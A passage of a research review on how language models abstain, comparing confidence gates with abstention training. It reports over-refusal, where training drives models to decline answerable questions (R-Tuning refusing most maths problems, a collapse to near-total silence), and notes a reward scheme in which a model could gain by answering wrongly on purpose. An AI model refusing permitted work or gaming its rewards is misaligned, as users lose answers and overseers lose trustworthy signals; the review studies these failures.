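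In long answers, a gate can remove doubtful claims and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into separate claims and score each one. The developer again sets the threshold by rank, using the highest score that any false claim received in each calibration answer. With 99 calibration answers and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores. If the system keeps only the claims that score above it, the chance that any false claim remains in a new answer is at most 5%. A biography might lose its dates but keep the person's profession. If no claims remain, the system has abstained. The guarantee doesn't cover how much of the answer is left, so a few vague statements would satisfy it.

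### What breaks the promise

These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration questions with future ones would not change their joint probability. Suppose a gate's released answers are wrong 1% of the time for well-known people and 11% of the time for obscure ones. If obscure people make up a tenth of the released calibration answers, the error rate is 2%. If their share later grows to half, the error rate rises to 6%, even though the model and threshold are unchanged. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments rarely meet the assumption, and deliberately test their rules on kinds of problems not used for calibration.

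Dong and Shinnou's guarantee also requires the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed. When a supplier updates the model or a developer fine-tunes it, both the answers and the scores change. The fall in the value of token entropy after fine-tuning shows how large the effect on scores can be. A developer who relies on a guarantee would need to recalibrate after each update.

Mistakes in the calibration labels cause a different problem, because the bound covers only the errors that the marking detects. If the marking misses a third of the wrong answers, a certified limit of 3.6% corresponds to a real limit of 5.4%. More calibration data would tighten the bound but would not correct for the missed errors. Automatic marking of open answers is often rough. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli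 relied on overlapping words, but a sentence that names the wrong city can share nearly all its words with one that names the right city.

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average risk of error, and the risk can be much higher for some groups of questions. Calibrating separately for each group helps if the developer knows the groups and has enough graded answers in each. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% on questions about obscure people, with 95% confidence, would take at least 59 released answers about them, even if all were correct. Calibration cannot provide a guarantee for a single question, which has only one outcome and no earlier results from which to estimate the risk.

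### Declining people on purpose

The methods so far assume that whoever runs the gate wants it to reflect real uncertainty. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider an operator who misuses it to turn people away. Regulators might notice if a lender rejected the applicants it wanted to avoid, so it could instead label them "uncertain" and send them through a review so slow and demanding that many give up. The records would show few rejections, and the system would appear careful.

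An attack called Mirage shows that this is feasible. It trains a classifier normally on most people, but for a chosen group it pushes the probabilities towards an even split while keeping the correct label ahead. With C possible labels, the target probability for the correct label is ε + (1 − ε)/C, where ε is its lead over each other label. For a loan with two outcomes and ε = 0.2, that is 0.6 against 0.4. A gate that requires a probability of at least 0.75 will then decline nearly everyone in the group, although the model still predicts their repayment correctly.

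In one experiment on a public set of credit records, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. Accuracy in this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, and overall accuracy also barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

The proposed check, Confidential Guardian, tests the model's calibration. An auditor sorts the predictions for a set of reference cases by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each range. Mirage creates a gap between the two around 60% confidence, because it fills that range with people whose outcomes the model predicts far more accurately than that. In the credit experiment, the gap in the targeted range was 11 percentage points, and the average gap over all ranges rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points.

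A lender could send the auditor invented confidence scores, and even an honest lender might refuse to hand over its model. The researchers solve both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving to another party that a value meets a condition without revealing the value. The lender first commits to a model. It then proves that this model produced the scores for the reference cases and that the gap in every range is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

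The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small credit model, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. It would take an estimated 333 seconds per case for an image classifier that predicts age from faces, or almost four days for 1,000 cases. The study didn't test any large language models, which have far more parameters than either.

The audit can also miss an attack. If the reference cases include few people from the targeted group, the gap hardly shows, and the auditor may not know which group to include. Models can be underconfident by accident, so the researchers treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of bad intent. The operator of a text generator might not need to retrain the model, because it could raise the gate's threshold for selected users instead. A proof that covers only the model's confidence scores would not reveal that change, so an auditor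 would also have to check the threshold applied to each user.

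## Can "I don't know" be built into the architecture?

A gate leaves the model unchanged, but some researchers would rather change the model because they think the usual design has no way to represent ignorance. In *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kanber (2025) attributes hallucinations mainly to the output layer, which makes the model pick a token from a fixed vocabulary even when it has no basis for an answer. Kanber proposes adding one token, ABSTAIN, to the vocabulary.

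Critics of the softmax also object that its probabilities don't distinguish missing knowledge from legitimate ambiguity. A model that hasn't learned which of two towns someone was born in might give each a probability of 50%. It should also give 50% to each side of a simulated coin toss, even though it isn't missing any knowledge there.

### What the softmax loses

The critics are right that the two probabilities alone can't show which case applies. The softmax also discards some information. Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

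exp(u_i + c) / Σ_j exp(u_j + c) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

Two scores of 9 therefore give the same probabilities as two scores of 0. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities, ordinary training does not make the overall level of the scores a measure of how much evidence the model has. Even if the level did measure evidence, the probabilities would not reflect it.

The model can still express ignorance. It can give "I don't know" a probability of 80% after the question about the birthplace and almost zero after the request for a coin toss, so softmax probabilities alone can separate the two cases.

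The output layer also doesn't necessarily erase differences between internal states. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes 128,256 scores from a final state of 4,096 numbers. A linear map from so few numbers to so many generally preserves differences, so two different final states usually produce different distributions. The difference may lie in the tiny probabilities of unlikely tokens, where a summary such as entropy doesn't reveal it. Earlier layers can hold more useful evidence, as the classifier built on the Commit-Abstain Circuit showed. The softmax objection is a good reason not to rely on a simple summary of next-token probabilities, but it doesn't show that hallucination is built into the architecture.

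An ABSTAIN token would itself be an entry in the softmax, so if a softmax could not express ignorance, adding the token would not help. Its practical advantage is that software can read its probability in one step, whereas the probability of declining in words is spread over many phrases. In the birthday example, whether greedy decoding produced "I don't know" depended on the date format.

### Teaching a model to use an extra token

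Classifiers with an extra "reject" label existed before chatbots, but it is hard to decide which training examples should carry the label. As with "I don't know" in pretraining text, a well-trained network uses the label about as often as similar training examples carry it, whether or not it would have got those examples wrong. The label is a useful warning only if it tends to appear where the model would otherwise make errors.

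SelectiveNet, a later design by Geifman and El-Yaniv, learns when to abstain without reject labels. It gives an image classifier a second output for accepting or rejecting each input, and training lowers the loss on accepted inputs. The network could lower this loss by accepting only the easiest images, so training also penalises it if the share it accepts falls below a target.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues proposed an [IDK] token for language models in 2024. Their training objective moves probability to the token when the model's prediction is wrong. Kanber instead shuffles or alters some of the training inputs and makes ABSTAIN the correct output for them.

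Kanber first tried this on a tiny network that maps one token to another. The training data included 20 common pairs 100 times each and 20 rare pairs once each, and left out 20 other pairs. Without ABSTAIN, the network gave confident wrong answers for 95% of the unseen pairs. With ABSTAIN, it abstained on all of them and still got every common pair right, but it also abstained on 45% of the rare pairs. Kanber describes this as appropriate uncertainty, although the network had answered every rare pair correctly without ABSTAIN.

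The result for unseen pairs may also have a simpler explanation. The method damages an input by shifting it to another token in a vocabulary of only 100, and some shifts may land on the "unseen" tokens. In that case, the network would have learned during training to decline the inputs used to test it. The preprint doesn't give the range of the shifts.

A second experiment used a small version of BERT, an older language model, on questions about supplied passages. The table shows averages over three training runs. The "wrong" column is what remains after subtracting right and declined answers, assuming that accuracy was measured over all questions.

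| Contexts damaged in training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Nonsense questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0.3% | 41.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 2.3% | 41.7% | 55.5% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 36.3% | 94.5% |

Kanber suggests 10% as the best compromise. At that setting the model declined most nonsense questions, but its error rate on genuine questions barely changed, so it had learned to recognise nonsense rather than its own mistakes. The 20% setting looks more promising because it removed 5.6 percentage points of wrong answers and only 2.6 points of right ones, though accuracy varied by about as much between runs. The experiment also provides little evidence about vocabularies, because BERT models usually answer such questions by marking a span of the passage rather than choosing tokens to write.

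### Warming up on random noise

Another approach changes how training starts. In *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2024) attribute overconfidence to the random weights networks usually start with, which can make a network strongly favour one label before it has learned anything. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026).

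One remedy for overconfidence imitates the brain's spontaneous activity before birth. The network first trains on images of pure noise, each with a random label. Since nothing in the noise predicts the label, the loss is lowest when the network gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10%. When training on real images begins, the network's confidence matches its accuracy because both are at chance.

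To measure calibration, the researchers grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the other 40 have 60% confidence and 55% accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

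The preprint's experiments used simple image classifiers with two to six layers, trained on 500 to 32,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Noise training raised accuracy and lowered the calibration error at every combination of depth and data size, with the clearest drop in calibration error in deep networks with little data. In six-layer networks trained on 4,000 images, the gap between average confidence and average accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.43), although the test used only ten networks, too few to rule out a small gap. When shown photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, noise-trained networks were less confident than ordinary ones, and their confidence better separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The preprint's text gives p-values for these comparisons, but the sizes of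 the improvements appear only in graphs.

In its press release *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*, KAIST, the researchers' university, anticipates uses in medical and generative AI and in the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models. The preprint is also optimistic, but it acknowledges that the networks were small, the tasks were simple and the method was not tested on language models.

The benefit may not carry over to language models. A classifier can signal ignorance by giving ten labels 10% each, but a text generator that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens writes gibberish, so it would still need a gate or a phrase for declining. Large language models' overconfidence also doesn't seem to come from their initialization, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

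*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) also points to later training, reporting that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and gradually become overconfident. Its remedy adds loss terms that keep the model close to its early predictions and to the structure of its early features. The tests covered eight models, including image classifiers and language models from the Llama and Qwen families. Both accounts could be true, since a network can start overconfident, improve and then become overconfident again, but in that case a good starting point would not be enough.

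Noise can also come after training. *Slumbering to Precision* (2026) describes a "sleep" phase in which a trained network processes noise that resembles its usual inputs and adjusts its weights without labels. This improved several measures of calibration.

### Weighing memory against a supplied text

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, change neither the model nor its training. Their method, Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, changes how the software chooses each token. The model processes the question alone, then with a supplied text, and then with that text and an instruction to abstain if necessary. The software mixes the three sets of scores:

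d = w_p · d_p + w_c · d_c + (1 − w_p − w_c) · d_a

The scores d_p come from the question alone, so they reflect the model's memory. d_c reflects the text, and d_a comes from the prompt with the instruction. Any weight not given to memory or the text goes to abstention.

Each source is weighted by how much more certain it makes the model than a blank prompt does. Let r_p and r_c be the fractions by which memory and text, respectively, lower the entropy of the next token. The weights are w_p = r_p² / (r_p + r_c) and w_c = r_c² / (r_p + r_c). If memory lowers the entropy by 10% and the text lowers it by 90%, they get weights of 0.01 and 0.81, which leaves 0.18 for abstention. If both lower it by only 10%, each gets 0.05 and abstention gets 0.90.

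To test this, the researchers sampled several answers to each question from a model and kept the questions it answered either consistently well or never correctly. They paired each question with a relevant text and an irrelevant one. In a quarter of the resulting items, neither the model's memory nor the text contained the answer, so the system should decline to answer. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on trivia questions as shares of all items, calculated from the published scores.

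| Method | Right | Correctly declined | Needlessly declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the text | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Prompt with an instruction to abstain | 45% | 19% | 22% | 14% |
| Threshold on entropy | 45% | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| Mixing memory and text, no abstention | 67% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Contrastive Decoding with Abstention | 60% | 17% | 9% | 14% |

The last row shows a version that smooths the weights from one token to the next. Compared with a similar method that never abstains, its share of right answers was 7 percentage points lower and its share of wrong answers was 18 points lower. The plain instruction left just as few wrong answers, but it made the model decline far more questions it could have answered.

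The method takes roughly twice as much computation as greedy decoding. Kim and colleagues tested it on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and left out questions that a model sometimes got right, which removed the hardest cases. The method also relies on the model's certainty. If the model is wrongly sure that Obama was born in Chicago, the method gives memory a high weight and abstention a low one.

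### Naming the kind of ignorance

None of these designs gives a reason for declining to answer. The user can't tell whether the system found conflicting evidence, in which case they need to weigh the sources, or no evidence, in which case they need to find a source.

*Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) proposes a control unit that records a cause whenever it stops. The preprint contains a proof and worked examples but no experiment. The unit receives a situation as a list of numbers and compares it with its "regimes", each of which can represent certain patterns. The residual is the part of the situation that the active regimes can't represent. If the situation is (3, 4) and the only active regime represents just the first number, the residual is 4.

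The unit acts if the residual is low and the permitted actions don't conflict. Otherwise it tries to reinterpret the situation or extend a regime. It can stop for one of three recorded causes:

- It runs out of attempts, for instance because one regime favours approving a payment and another favours declining it.
- It can't represent part of the situation, such as the contents of a document that nobody supplied.
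- A regime forbids the action, which makes this a safety refusal and not an abstention.

The proof that the unit always stops depends on a counter that limits the number of attempts. It guarantees that the unit records a cause, but not that the cause is correct. The way the unit extends its regimes is also a problem, because it adds a direction taken from the residual itself, which generally absorbs some of the residual. In the example, adding the second number to the regime would bring the residual to zero, and the unit could then act without having gained any evidence. Whether it extends the regime or stops depends on how heavily the designer penalizes extra storage.

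Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different way of separating conflict from ignorance on larger models. Their AAAI paper, *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, calls it Aspect-Based Causal Abstention. The method builds on the observation that a model may hold several answers but give only the most familiar one. When asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all named Quasimodo, a character in a novel. A prompt about the cathedral's history can bring up real people instead.

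The method has three steps:

1. Two copies of the model discuss which angles on the question matter, such as history or literature, and give each a weight.
2. For each angle, the model writes several lines of reasoning and several answers. The software gives the angle a trust score.
3. The software turns the best answer from each angle into a vector that represents its meaning. It then finds the weighted average direction and measures how far the answers deviate from it.

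Two equally weighted answers with vectors at right angles would each deviate from the average direction by 45 degrees, and two identical answers by 0. If the average deviation is large, the answers conflict, so the system declines and explains the disagreement. If the average direction is close to that of phrases such as "I don't know", it declines for lack of knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers.

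The trust score comes from a causal inference formula that adds a correction to an average. As printed, the correction is always zero, because it sums the differences between the answers' scores and the average for the same line of reasoning, and these cancel out. The trust score is therefore the average log-probability of the answers, an ordinary measure of confidence.

The experiments also suggest that the angles matter more than the statistics. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 on four datasets that include questions or claims the model should decline to settle.

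| Dataset | Plain prompt | Method without angles | One round, one sample per angle | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 83.8% | 86.9% | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| KUQ (unanswerable questions) | 74.8% | 73.3% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 62.0% | 62.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| AbstainQA (academic questions) | 64.2% | 67.6% | 69.1% | 69.6% |

On TruthfulQA, the system handled 96% of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 48%. On AVeriTeC, the share rose only from 28% to 39%, so the system still gave a definite verdict on most claims with missing or contradictory evidence.

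AVeriTeC labels claims with conflicting evidence separately from those with insufficient evidence, so the system's stated reasons can be checked. When the system rightly declined, it wrongly cited a lack of knowledge for 14.3% of the claims with conflicting evidence and conflict for 18.7% of those with insufficient evidence. If those rates apply to GPT-4.1, the system declined and gave the right reason for only about a third of the claims it should have declined.

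The method also ran on Llama 3.3 70B, where it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 68.5% to 75.9%. It is the only design here that researchers tried on a commercial chatbot model, and it works entirely through prompts and sampled answers, with no change to the architecture.

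## Does training a model to abstain work better than filtering its answers?

Developers can filter a model's answers, or they can use abstention training, which teaches the model itself to write "I don't know". Researchers mostly developed the two approaches separately and judged them by different measures, so they were hard to compare.

### Training on labels

R-Tuning (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) teaches a model to abstain by fine-tuning it to express doubt about the training questions it got wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the reference answer to each question and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. They counted "unsure" as an abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead sampled 256 answers to each question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of them was right.

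Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* that simply splitting questions into known and unknown can make a model answer only when it is very certain. They instead use three bands, based on how often the model answers a question correctly. For questions it usually gets right, training treats "I don't know" as a bad reply. For those it gets right only some of the time, training reinforces the correct answer. "I don't know" is the target only for questions it rarely gets right.

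The labels also go out of date, because they describe the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### Training on rewards

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, works without such labels, using reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under the threshold rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. Zhang and colleagues group TruthRL with reinforced hesitation, a 2025 method by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, because it also rewards the outcomes of the model's own attempts.

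For each training question, the model writes a group of replies. An algorithm called GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive values more likely. Suppose a group of five has one right answer, two abstentions and two wrong answers. The average reward is −0.2, so the abstentions are above average and training encourages them. With three right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is 0.4 and training discourages abstaining.

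If the reward is −1 for everything except a right answer, an abstention scores the same as an error, so the model learns to guess. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which answered questions from the CRAG benchmark using retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
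| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and still gave more right answers than the untrained model. On questions that almost no method could answer, it declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

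Training involved more of a trade-off when the models had no retrieved documents. Averaged over four datasets, TruthRL cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. R-Tuning reduced right answers much further, to 9.8%. It also generalized poorly to GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The model solved 83% of these problems without either method and 84.6% with TruthRL, but with R-Tuning it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%.

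### Why the answer rate is hard to adjust

Developers can change a gate's coverage immediately by moving its threshold, whereas a trained model has one built-in answer rate. To get other rates, they could train several versions with different rewards for abstaining. When Wei and colleagues raised that reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, the share of CRAG questions that the model declined to answer rose from 15% to 24% and then to 34%.

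Zhang and colleagues found much less control on short factual questions without documents. They trained three models on each of three datasets with the same three rewards. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In a test of more closely spaced rewards on Qwen2.5 7B, the model answered nearly everything when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. Its coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

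Dividing by the standard deviation could explain the jump. Suppose a group has three wrong answers and two abstentions. If the reward for abstaining is 0, the abstentions get a value of 1.22 and the wrong answers get −0.82. If the reward is −0.9, the values are the same, because the division cancels the size of the difference. The exact reward for abstaining matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

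Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the penalty for errors can lose its effect in a similar way. When a model answers so rarely that each group contains at most one answer, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 points should train the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%, but at this stage training encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance.

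### How training can silence a model

Che and colleagues also describe a more extreme failure, in which a model stops answering questions it can answer. Let P be the probability that the model answers, q the chance that its answer is right, and λ the penalty for an error. The average gain from answering is m = q − λ(1 − q). Training adjusts an internal score v, which determines P through P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It also includes an anchor of strength β, a penalty for moving away from the original model's score v_0. The total push on v is

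P(1 − P) · [m − β(v − v_0)]

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. It multiplies both the reward and the anchor, so the incentive to answer and the pull back towards the original model both nearly vanish when the model almost never answers.

This does harm mainly because all questions share a network. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to decline only the questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and that a correct answer gains one point while an error loses 4.5. Answering then gains an average of 0.725 points on an easy question and loses 3.4 on a hard one. Because the loss on hard questions is larger than the gain on easy ones, training can lower the answer rate for both. The average reward still rises from −1.34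 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The researchers reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by making it choose between an "answer" token and a "refuse" token before each reply. On 500 held-out questions from a high-accuracy group, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, which is good evidence that those questions caused the drop.

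A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and stayed silent for about 6,000 steps before partly recovering.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work to explain why trained models settle into narrow, cautious answer rates. It better explains why a model would abstain on almost every question than it explains their own results, in which TruthRL models answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with TruthRL's success, because its penalty is only 1 point and its training data may include enough answerable questions that answering everything doesn't lose points on average.

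### Attempts to repair the reward

Two other methods change the value assigned to an abstention in training. *TIAR* (2026) adds s(1 − 2p) to the value from GRPO, where p is the share of the group's answers that are right and s sets the strength of the adjustment. This raises the abstention's value by 0.5s if one answer in four is right and lowers it by 0.5s if three in four are.

*UCPO* (2026) also replaces the fixed treatment of abstentions with one that changes during training. It reports that adding DAPO, an algorithm that discards groups of replies that all have the same reward, further raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on GPQA, from 17.2 to 23.5. But DAPO with a simple reward for uncertainty reached 22.7, so UCPO's own mechanism added little on GPQA.

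Che and colleagues proved that discarding uniform groups can't prevent the collapse, because the expected update per generated reply stays the same. Preventing it requires changing either the rewards or the way training turns them into values. TIAR and UCPO change how rewards become values, so the proof doesn't rule them out.

Che and colleagues' own remedy takes abstention out of training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, and a threshold on c decides what to release after training. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), introduced by Damani and colleagues in 2025, likewise rewards both correctness and accurate confidence. In Che and colleagues' version, with Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

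reward = αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term gives the highest average reward when the model's reported confidence matches its chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that part of the reward averages 0.76 if the model reports 60% and 0.67 if it reports 90%.

The term αY keeps a model from earning more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Without it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, earns 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that α must be above 1 for higher accuracy always to increase the average reward.

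Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way raised its coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its activations with a linear probe, so their remedy for abstention training is in effect a filter on its answers. They did not test whether a model can learn to write reliable confidence scores in its reply.

### Comparing methods at the same coverage

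TruthRL's low error rate doesn't show that it is good at choosing when to decline, because the same training also taught it to answer more questions correctly. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues measured each trained model's coverage and set a gate on the original model to release the same number of answers. They call this matched coverage. They then split the risk exactly into parts:

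risk = r_0/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here c is the coverage and r_0 is the original model's error rate on all questions. Answering ability, G_ans, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of answers given. Distinguishing ability, G_dis, is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

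The table applies this to an invented set of 100 questions. The original model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and both systems answer 70.

| Original answer | Outcome afterwards | Gate | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | 52 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Declined | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 9 |
| Wrong | Declined | 24 | 24 |

The gate gives 16 wrong answers out of 70, a risk of 22.9%, while the trained model gives 11, a risk of 15.7%. Both have a distinguishing ability of 24/30, or 80%, compared with 40% for declining at random. The entire difference in risk comes from answering ability, which is (7 − 2)/70, or 7.1%, for the trained model and 0 for the gate, because a gate cannot change an answer.

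The split is an imperfect measure of judgement because it credits an abstention whenever the original model was wrong, even if training has since taught the model the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues applied the split to Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short factual questions, Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.29% over the nine combinations of model and question set. A gate using token probabilities averaged only 59.47%, and one asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 74.84%. A gate using semantic entropy, with ten extra answers per question, averaged 84.64%. It beat TruthRL in six of the nine combinations and was never more than one percentage point behind. TruthRL's remaining advantage was its answering ability, which averaged 5.07%.

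### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If better answers explain the advantage, a developer could train only for accuracy and add abstention afterwards with a filter. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The first stage uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The second stage fits a confidence estimator to the trained model and sets a confidence threshold for answering.

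The table shows the average risk over the nine combinations. In each row, the gates answer as many questions as the trained method in the first column. TruthRL is the version with a reward of 0 for abstaining.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Original model, entropy gate | Original model, probe gate | TAPS, entropy gate | TAPS, probe gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
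| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a gate on a model with no extra training. TAPS with a probe had a risk 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Across all three reward settings, it led TruthRL by an average of 1.5 points and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

TAPS with a probe leads TruthRL overall only because it was 5 points better on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. The results therefore support the claim that a gate can match the best of these trained methods and remain adjustable, but not that it is generally more accurate.

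Accuracy training also affects the gate. It raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but on Llama it often made the model's own confidence signals much less informative. A probe stayed more informative because the researchers refitted it after training.

The evidence covers only open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and short factual answers. The researchers trained each model on the dataset they tested it on, so the results don't show how well TAPS works on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 91% of 300 samples. Most of its errors were correct answers marked wrong.

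### Does the decision transfer to other questions?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), another October 2026 preprint, covers a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and a change of dataset. It gives a right answer a score of 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and declining 0. These are the scores from the earlier threshold scheme multiplied by 1 − t, so a system scores above zero only if the accuracy of its answers exceeds t.

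They compared three approaches:

- Reinforcement learning taught the model to answer or decline at a stated threshold. The four variants differed in how training grouped the replies, how many thresholds it used for each question, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold.
- A calibrated filter asked the original model whether its answer was true, and converted the result into a probability using 500 marked TriviaQA questions.
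- A learned selector used a small trained add-on to judge whether an answer was right. Its training data were 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the researchers calibrated it in the same way.

The table averages the scores and coverage over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The reinforcement-learning row shows the best of the four variants.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Risk |
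|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always declining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, where the filter released only 2 of 2,000 answers. Giving the filter the selector's training labels did not help, because rescaling a single score cannot change the order of the answers.

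The reinforcement-learning results are inconclusive. Differences between the variants changed direction across training runs, and all the confidence intervals included zero. Terven and colleagues point out an obstacle similar to the cancellation in GRPO. If all the replies in a group are answers, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences within the group stay the same. The comparison with the selector was also unequal, because reinforcement learning used only 504 questions.

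None of the methods transferred well to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, where all scored below a program that always declines. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of answers can be wrong if the score is to stay above zero, but 34% of the selector's answers were wrong. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the probabilities it had learned on TriviaQA were too high for the new questions.

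The grading may exaggerate the problem because it accepted only exact matches to listed answers. A partial review found 19 correct answers marked wrong among 75 NQ-Open replies. After these corrections, the selector's score was too close to zero for the researchers to tell whether it was positive or negative.

TruthRL transferred better in tests by Wei and colleagues, who trained on CRAG and also saw large gains on three other datasets. This doesn't show that training transfers better than filtering, because their penalty was only 1 point, compared with the equivalent of 1.9 and 5.7 points here, and their best results came with retrieved documents.

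### When training may be the better choice

A model trained to abstain needs no extra component when it runs, which matters if a developer releases it for others to install and can't ensure they will add a gate. Saving compute is a weaker reason to avoid gates, because a probe takes little compute to run once fitted.

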